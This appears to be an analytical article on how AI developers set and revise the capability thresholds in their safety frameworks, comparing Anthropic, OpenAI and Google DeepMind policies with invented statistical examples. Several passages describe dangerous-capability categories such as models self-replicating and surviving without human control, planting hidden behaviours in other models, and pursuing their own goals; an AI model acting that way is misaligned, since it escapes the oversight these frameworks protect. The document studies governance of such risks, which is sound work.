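# How AI developers change the thresholds that trigger disclosure of dangerous capabilities, and what the changes signal

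## What a disclosure threshold is and the ways it can be moved

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These documents have different titles but are generally called safety frameworks. Most are built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, that triggers duties once the developer judges that a model has reached it. Many of these duties concern safeguards and security, but some require the developer to inform the public or a government. A capability threshold that carries a duty to disclose is a disclosure threshold.

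Anthropic introduced the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that works on measuring dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds, but developers still set the thresholds themselves. All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, so developers can change the thresholds later.

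### The parts of a framework

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reduces a framework to two components. First, the developer states in advance the conditions under which further developing or releasing a model could be too dangerous without more protection. Second, it commits to add that protection, or to stop, once those conditions hold. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that the framework uses capability as a proxy for risk.

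*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, compares four kinds of threshold. Thresholds on computing power are the easiest to measure, but a model that took more computation to train is not always more dangerous. Risk thresholds address the danger directly, but nobody can estimate risk reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much a model contributes to a specified harmful scenario, and realistic scenarios are hard to write. Capability thresholds are a compromise and the most common choice for cyber risk, but they require somebody to test for an ability and then decide whether the model has it.

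METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and other provisions. All twelve describe safeguards on release and some form of oversight. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Nine specify when the developer runs its tests, but only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Nine include capability thresholds, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had published frameworks without them.

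The three best-known frameworks name their levels differently, and the names do not line up.

- Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on) are grades of protection. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, a separate Capability Threshold determined when a model needed the next grade.
- High and Critical, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), are grades of ability. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent.
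- Critical Capability Levels, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Companies that worry about the same danger describe it in different terms. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level includes automating an operation from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind asks whether the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". An outside tester could at least try to check a model against OpenAI's wording, but checking it against Google DeepMind's would also require an estimate of real-world harm.

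### One model, from test to published report

OpenAI's framework lays out the steps in the most detail. This section describes the April 2025 version, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

When OpenAI wants to release a new model, it first decides whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers any other new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risks. If it is unclear whether a deployment is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides.

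The model then goes through automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set beforehand to signal that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The testers try to imitate a determined attacker by using the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it use tools and work in steps. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what others could get the model to do. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

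The Safety Advisory Group then reads the report and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as work with human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI says the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score on a test that the group considers unsound need not count as a crossing. If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the group may end its review there.

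If the group finds that the model is High, the model needs security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

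Publication is the last step. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, whether or not the model crosses the High threshold. If the model crosses it, OpenAI must also publish information about the safeguards. This material normally appears in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of it to protect intellectual property or safety.

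Google ties disclosure to its levels much more loosely. When a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities. It "may also consider" sharing with other outside organisations. As worded, the provision does not call for disclosure when a model reaches a level but has adequate mitigations.

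### Which way is down

Lowering a capability threshold tightens a developer's commitment, because a less capable model then triggers it and the developer has to act earlier. Raising the threshold loosens the commitment, since models can become more capable before any new duties apply. This is the reverse of ordinary speech, in which lowering the bar means asking less of somebody. A headline that a company "lowered its safety threshold" could therefore mean that the commitment became stricter or looser, depending on whether the writer was using the framework's sense or the everyday one.

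Whether a developer has tightened or loosened a commitment depends on the whole commitment, and the threshold is only one part of it. For example, a developer could lower its threshold for biological weapons and, in the same policy revision, replace a ban on release with a duty to write an internal memo. More models would then trigger the threshold, but triggering it would no longer block their release.

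### Six ways to move a bar

The same imaginary developer, Acme, has six ways to change when its threshold takes effect or what happens then. It can redefine the level, add a level below it, change the standard of evidence, change when tests must run, change which models the framework covers, or change the consequence of reaching the threshold.

The most visible way to move a threshold is to redefine it. If Acme changes its threshold from "finds unknown flaws in commercial software" to "finds unknown flaws in hardened military software", a model has to do more to reach it, so Acme has raised the threshold. A developer can also raise a loosely worded threshold without editing it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that several cyber thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, and that developers have to judge for themselves how much help that is. If a company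 came to require more help before calling it "significant", it would have raised its threshold even though the wording stayed the same. Critics whom Pistillo surveys doubt that thresholds open to such different readings can work as triggers.

Acme might instead keep its cyber threshold and add a lower "watch" level at which monthly monitoring begins. How much this tightens the commitment depends on what Acme must do at the new level. Google added lower levels of this kind in April 2026. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below each Critical Capability Level so that no model reaches that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since an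 alert that triggers too early is of little use. But Google does not publish the alert thresholds in its framework, so a reader of the framework would not see that one had changed.

The evidentiary standard is how sure the developer must be before it treats a threshold as reached. Acme used to act when tests demonstrated an ability, and it now acts when tests fail to rule it out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses similar language ("we cannot rule out") about a model called Astra. Some weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI states no level of confidence for its "holistic judgment", and the Frontier Model Forum lists how much evidence is needed to establish a crossing among the industry's open questions. If a framework doesn't put the standard in writing, the developer can change it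 without amending the framework.

The timing of tests matters because a threshold has no effect until someone tests for it. Acme used to test every model before its own staff could use it. It now tests only before public release, so staff may use a model for months before anyone checks its level. OpenAI requires tests before deployment and will choose an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Both conditions are matters of judgement, so how often Google tests depends partly on what it expects to find.

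Changing which models a framework covers has a similar effect. Acme's framework applied to every model it trained, and now applies only to those it sells. Real frameworks also exempt some models. OpenAI explains in a footnote that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. Google may skip its assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the responsible internal body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a critical level. Neither exemption looks unreasonable, but changing a few words in either could take many models out of testing.

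The last way is to keep the threshold and the tests but change what the developer must do when a model crosses the threshold. Acme had promised to withhold any such model until outsiders had examined it, and it now promises a two-page summary within ninety days. The exact wording of these promises matters. In the table of thresholds in its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that for a Critical model it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt is severe, but it ends once OpenAI has written the standard, which it must then meet.

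A single revision can combine several of these methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. The company updated two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changed the dates that its reports cover, the scope of redactions and the review process. Readers cannot tell from the wording of the two thresholds alone whether such a set of changes tightens or loosens the commitment overall.

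### How the evidentiary standard moves the effective bar

Whether a model triggers a threshold can depend heavily on the standard of evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer scores its models on a test of hacking ability and sets the threshold at 50. The scores are noisy because a different choice of tasks or prompts would give the same model a different score. Assume the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of measured scores fall within 10 points of the true one. If *s* is the true score and *c* is the measured score at which the developer acts, the chance that the model triggers the threshold is Φ((*s* − *c*)/10), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the true score is 45 and the developer acts at a measured score of 50, this chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

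The developer now considers two changes. It could lower the written threshold to 40, or it could keep the threshold at 50 and act unless it is 95% confident that the model is below it. A model truly at 50 would score below 33.6 only 5% of the time (50 − 1.645 × 10 ≈ 33.6), so under the second change the developer must act on any score of 33.6 or higher. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the opposite rule, under which the developer acts only when it is 95% confident that the model has crossed the threshold.

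| Rule (invented example) | Acts on a measured score above | True score 30 | True score 45 | True score 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50, score taken at face value | 50 | 2% | 31% | 69% |
| Threshold lowered to 40, score taken at face value | 40 | 16% | 69% | 93% |
| Threshold 50, "cannot be ruled out" at 95% | 33.6 | 36% | 87% | 98% |
| Threshold 50, "shown to be crossed" at 95% | 66.4 | under 0.1% | 2% | 13% |

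Changing the stated threshold moves the effective threshold by 10 points. Changing the standard of evidence moves it by more than 16 points, in either direction, while the stated threshold stays at 50. Someone who compared only the stated thresholds in two editions of the framework would notice only the smaller change.

Triggering earlier causes more false alarms. Models with true scores of 30 and 45 are both below the original threshold of 50, so any alarm they trigger is false. For the weaker model, the false alarm rate rises from about one in 44 when the developer takes scores at face value to more than one in three under "cannot be ruled out". Each false alarm may mean a delayed release, or safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. But the developer also catches more of the models that are above the threshold. If a model's true score is 55, the developer misses it 31% of the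 time when taking scores at face value, 2% of the time under "cannot be ruled out", and 87% of the time when insisting on proof. These rates don't settle which rule is right, since that depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm.

Most actual frameworks have no single decisive score, though METR names xAI and Magic as the exceptions that lean heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The errors are probably not symmetrical either. If OpenAI is right to treat a test result as a lower bound, scores tend to understate true ability, and the share of missed crossings would be higher than in the table.

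How often and how well a developer tests also affects whether a model triggers disclosure. A model with a true score of 45 has a 31% chance of scoring over 50 on one test, and a 52% chance of doing so at least once on two tests with independent errors. Better tests reduce the false alarms that a cautious rule produces. If the developer halves the standard deviation to 5, "cannot be ruled out" at 95% means acting on scores above about 41.8, and the false alarms for the model at 30 fall from 36% to 1%. For the model at 45 they fall only to 74%, because it is still hard to rule out that a model so close to the threshold has crossed it.

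## 2023 to 2024: the first thresholds and the first rewrite

The first safety frameworks use if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the promised protections must be in place before work on it continues. METR, then called ARC Evals, originated the approach, and Anthropic credited it as the inspiration for the first framework in September 2023. An if-then commitment lets a company keep building models without first deciding how to handle far more capable ones. The company also makes its promise before it has a particular model, and the money it hopes to earn from that model, at stake.

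### The first promises

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. The policy defined one higher level, ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic's main commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to comply with the corresponding safety procedures.

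A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Only the second criterion had a numerical threshold. Anthropic would give the model tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic listed five tasks and called them examples and placeholders.

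If a model triggered a test and the containment measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would have to write new tests and update the public policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

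Anthropic's board had to approve every update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on policy changes. The company had to add each update to the public document before it took effect. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and present its case publicly as far as it could.

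OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI would score each model, before and after adding safeguards, as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. After safeguards, a model had to score Medium or below to be released and High or below to be developed further. These limits also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a level, so in principle the company had to act before any test showed that the model had reached it.

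OpenAI's procedure for changing the Beta was internal. A team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI promised to show the documents to the board and staff, subject to redactions, but did not promise to publish a change before applying it.

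OpenAI described its levels as speculative and expected to refine them, and some readers wanted them lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary, expressed the hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the finished version. TheZvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, judged the Critical thresholds too high, along with the High threshold for autonomy. The definition of Critical autonomy partly supports this objection. It included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, and OpenAI acknowledged in its rationale that such a model would be very difficult to control. The limit on development would therefore come too late unless OpenAI's forecasts gave it enough warning.

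Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The critique *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* counts seven Critical Capability Levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The first autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind paired the levels with graded protections against model theft and graded controls on deployment. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory and expected it to "evolve significantly". The company believed the models of the day did not yet pose these risks and aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

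Four days later, at the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that the sixteen signatories had also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments gave outsiders a reason to expect explanations, but each company could still choose its own thresholds.

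### Version 2.0 narrows the pause

Anthropic was also the first of these three companies to rewrite its framework. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October. It still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it omits the general promise to pause scaling or delay deployment. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot implement immediately, the company will instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards are ready.

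The new procedure has three parts. First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures. These must give the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but can be faster or simpler to implement. For instance, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers or move its weights to an isolated network. Second, if interim measures cannot reduce the risk enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. It expects to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. Third, Anthropic will not train another model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place, and it will pause a training run if the new model becomes as capable as the restricted one.

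Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept a narrower commitment to pause training, which Anthropic dropped in its February 2026 rewrite. Under version 1.0, a warning test could stop the training of the model that triggered it, even while Anthropic was still checking whether the warning was correct. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could use interim measures instead of the full standard for that model, and the explicit pause applied to later models that matched its capabilities. Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards needed for release were unfinished.

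Anthropic also moved the deadline for defining its ASL-4 tests. It had promised to define them before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.0 requires an assessment against the ASL-4 thresholds before Anthropic deploys an ASL-3 model, so it can train one before it finishes defining the tests.

### When to test, and what counts as a pass

Three of the four frameworks schedule their tests using two measures, one for training and one for later improvements. The training measure is effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains from better methods. A fourfold increase means that a model performs as though its developer had trained the earlier one with four times the computation.

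| Framework | Effective compute between tests | Time between tests | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI Beta, December 2023 | more than 2x | as often as needed | none stated |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | at least 6x |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains | no figure |

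The buffer is the distance between the point where a warning test triggers and the point where the model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the dangerous level at effective compute *T*, a test with a sixfold buffer triggers at *T*/6. Suppose a model falls just short of that point. Under Anthropic's first policy, the next test came after at most a fourfold increase, at 4 × *T*/6, or two thirds of *T*. That left some room for training to continue while staff ran the tests. Under Google's minimum figures, the next test could come at 6 × *T*/6, or *T*, so the model could reach the dangerous level just as the test fell due.

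In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, doubled the time interval and replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. It argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer, and admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The calculation above depends on knowing where *T* lies, so the sixfold figure was more precise than Anthropic could justify. But dropping it also removed a number that outsiders could have used to judge the tests.

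But version 2.0 also made the standard of evidence much stricter on paper, since doubt now counts towards stronger safeguards. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless it triggered a warning test. Anthropic must now make the case that a fully tested model is far enough below each threshold. The case has to cover the likely routes to harm, the test results, staff's efforts to draw out the model's abilities, and a forecast of further gains. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk.

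The tests became easier to change. Version 1.0 included sample tasks and the 50% pass mark in the policy, and required a policy update if Anthropic replaced a test that it found too cautious. Version 2.0 contains no fixed tests, because, Anthropic explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic must still get board approval for amendments to the policy and publish them before they take effect, now with a change log, but a new test no longer counts as an amendment.

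### Autonomy, cyber and the competitor footnote

Anthropic most clearly changed its threshold for autonomous capabilities. In version 1.0, passing half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks made a model ASL-3. In version 2.0, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of that length is only a checkpoint. By the time a model reaches it, Anthropic "aims" to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 security standard. It will also publish a progress update and begin testing for a new, higher threshold on AI research.

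A model reaches the new threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic quantified the second condition as two years of progress in one, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. It estimated that computing power, better algorithms and improvements after training together raised effective compute by about 35 times per year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3) from 2018 to 2024, and it rounded 35² to 1,000. A model that crosses this threshold needs at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require more.

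Anthropic raised its threshold for autonomy by moving the automatic trigger from the tasks to AI research. The company explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed abilities at that level would not require ASL-3. This is plausible, because even in 2023 it thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world by itself. But Anthropic gave no evidence for the new belief in the change log. Its early guesses about ASL-4 had also included models that would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. Version 2.0 requires at least ASL-3 security for a similar ability.

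Anthropic replaced the broad wording about catastrophic misuse with a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific background. Anthropic measured that help against what such people could do with the online resources of 2023, so the baseline would not rise as newer AI tools spread. It moved cyberattacks, which version 1.0 had included among the misuse risks, to a list of capabilities under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic would test for these capabilities before or after release, but no result would automatically require stronger safeguards.

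A 2024 footnote reversed Anthropic's earlier position on other developers. In 2023 Anthropic had excluded rivals' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", reasoning that another company's dangerous model did not make its own acceptable. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning is that its own contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The change log, which covers only "the most notable changes", does not mention the footnote.

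The same revision made some thresholds harder to reach, but it also strengthened Anthropic's duties to disclose. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to publish test results after deployment "where possible", sometimes with a delay. In Version 2.0, it added promises to notify a relevant US government body if a model requires more than ASL-2 protection, and to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model.

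### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic presented the rewrite as the result of a year's practice and published four lapses under the old policy:

- It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
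- Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. The new version relaxed or removed the rules on the deadline, the placeholder tasks and the buffer. A three-day delay does little to justify doubling the testing interval, since a short grace period would have solved the problem. The change log offers a better argument, that the three-month schedule had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. One careful test may well be more useful than two hurried ones, but Anthropic did not estimate how much the extra time would improve the tests.

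In an online discussion of the new version, one critic objected that the trigger now depended on the judgement of the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models. The critic had never considered version 1.0 much of a constraint, because Anthropic could always declare a test too cautious, but thought it had at least aimed to tie triggers to specific results. Another participant replied that version 1.0 had not fully specified any test or required Anthropic to design its tests before a training run. They added that under version 2.0, staff must first make the case that a model is below the threshold, so the chief executive can veto that case but cannot clear a model alone.

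The critic accepted both corrections and withdrew those points, but still argued that an "if" defined by a 50% pass rate was more objective than one defined by an internal process. This narrower complaint is sound for autonomy, where an outsider with access to the model could have repeated the published tasks and counted the passes. It is weaker for misuse, because version 1.0 never set a pass mark there. The reply about the veto is only partly reassuring, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the staff's case is good enough.

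The participant who defended the new procedure also worried about interim measures, because Anthropic could apparently keep a model in use under them indefinitely if the full ASL-3 standard proved impossible to implement. Version 2.0 sets a demanding test for those measures but no deadline for replacing them with the full standard. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop deploying a model to new customers if it proved more capable than the tests had shown, and to follow any resulting emergency with a detailed post-mortem and a change of policy.

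## February to September 2025: thresholds revised as models came close to them

The companies wrote their first thresholds for models that they did not expect to have for some time. By spring 2025 those models were closer. OpenAI said in April that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had not proved capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, but that it expected to soon have systems that would. A threshold's wording matters more to a company that may reach the threshold within months, because the wording determines what its next product will need. Between February and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published new versions of their thresholds.

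### Anthropic adds higher thresholds in March

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had one threshold for weapons and one for AI research. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic turned each into two.

Anthropic renamed its existing weapons threshold, significant help to people with a basic technical background, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also added CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it can substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic defines this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The new threshold tightened the policy, which had not previously described a level of weapons ability that would call for more than ASL-3 protection. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards but did not specify them, promising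 to do so later.

Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two and raised the minimum security for only the higher one. Version 2.0 had required at least ASL-3 security if a model met either of two conditions. In version 2.1, fully automating an entry-level researcher's work became AI R&D-4, and dramatically accelerating AI progress became AI R&D-5. A model at AI R&D-5 needs at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 minimum, though it had earlier expected to require more. At that level, it must also make a written case that identifies the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how it has reduced them.

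Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one. It disclosed this in its change log, explaining that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a loosening, because Anthropic no longer had a deadline for describing the next danger. The short-term effect was small, since the same revision supplied two of the missing thresholds.

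### OpenAI rewrites its framework in April

OpenAI replaced the December 2023 Beta of its Preparedness Framework with a second version on 15 April 2025. An appendix to the new version lists twelve "key changes". The table compares some of the differences between the two versions with that list.

| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Direction | Among the twelve items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
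| Levels below High | Low and Medium | None | Less disclosed | Yes |
| High, weapons | A person with basic training can make a weapon, or an expert can develop a novel threat | A novice can make a known biological or chemical weapon | Mostly raised | No |
| Critical, weapons | Includes enabling anyone to make a known weapon | Drops that route | Raised | No |
| Critical, cyber | Working exploits "across all software projects" | Working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Lowered | No |
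| Critical, AI research | Fully autonomous research | Superhuman research, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for months | Raised | Only the new category |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four levels | Left to other policies | Removed | Yes |
| Self-replication | Part of Critical autonomy | Studied, with no threshold | Removed | Only the new category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked with other weapons | Studied, with no threshold | Removed | Yes |
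| Timing of tests | Includes each doubling of effective compute | Tied mainly to deployment | Loosened | No |
| Models derived from one below High | No footnote exempting them | Ordinarily need no further safety measures | Loosened | No |
| Outside access | OpenAI will "continue to enable" it | At OpenAI's discretion | Loosened | No |
| Rivals without safeguards | No competitor clause | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards | Loosened | Yes, as a clarification |

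OpenAI removed Low and Medium because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That is fair as far as safeguards go, since neither level stopped a release. But the public could also use the levels to see how far a model had come, and a move from Low to Medium on the scorecard was an early warning. In OpenAI's Beta, a model reached Medium for cybersecurity if, for example, it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key parts of an attack, and Medium for weapons if it helped existing experts make a known weapon. OpenAI still promises to publish its evaluations for each tracked category, but it no longer assigns a level to results below High, so readers have to judge from the test results how close a model is to High.

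The thresholds moved in both directions. Under the Beta, a model that let anyone make a known biological weapon was Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards lowered its score to High. The same model is High in version 2, so OpenAI may develop and release it with the protections for that level. A model that helps an expert develop a new but fairly weak biological threat was High in 2023 and may now reach no threshold. OpenAI had included that case because it considered a weak novel threat "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". It did not explain in 2025 why the indicator had stopped being useful.

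However, version 2 measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's. OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which a model now reaches by breaking many hardened systems rather than all software. The High threshold for cyberattacks probably fell too. The Beta required "high-value exploits against hardened targets", while under version 2 automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" is enough. The list of twelve items includes none of these changes, so it omits edits that make OpenAI's duties stricter as well as edits that relax them.

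For AI research, the Beta's example of Critical ability was a model that could find and validate a twofold gain in computing efficiency by itself. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The new threshold is easier to check, because OpenAI gives a multiple, a base year and an example (going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks), but it is also much harder to reach. OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator, and that measure can trigger the threshold only after several months of very fast progress. The superhuman-agent criterion is meant to give earlier warning but has no numerical measure.

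### Why persuasion left the framework

Under the Beta's persuasion thresholds, a model rated High could persuade as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and one rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

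OpenAI's own explanation is narrower. The framework now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would not be possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
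- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its Preparedness Framework, arguing that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

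TheZvi, who had criticised the Beta's thresholds as too high, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He accepted that other teams and institutions could handle persuasion at the Medium level, but argued that a preparedness framework exists to track a danger long before it arrives. OpenAI's 2023 text supports him: it described a Critical model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it is hard to see how such a weapon could cause less than severe harm. OpenAI's case is much stronger for the persuasive abilities models had in 2025 than for the ability the threshold described. The other instruments also serve different purposes. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers do, but it does not commit OpenAI to test whether a model has become far more persuasive or to publish the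 answer. The Beta had also placed tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. Version 2 mentions both among its research categories, for which OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

The requirement that a danger be measurable also deserves some suspicion. It is practical, since a company cannot apply a threshold without a test, but it keeps abilities that nobody yet knows how to test off the tracked list, however bad they might be. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for moving self-replication to the research categories, where the threat models were not yet "sufficiently mature".

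### Tests, safeguards and outside access

OpenAI changed when it tests as well as what it tests for. The Beta tied tests to growth in effective compute, while version 2 ties them mainly to deployment. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weaker one for dropping the compute trigger altogether, since a large training run can still produce a much more capable model before anyone plans to release it.

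The footnote on derived models has a similar gap. The exemption is usually safe for a compressed copy of a model below the High threshold. But fine-tuning can add abilities, and the obvious way to find them is to run the tests that the company might skip under the exemption. The framework does cover updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI's routine monitoring has to detect the increase first.

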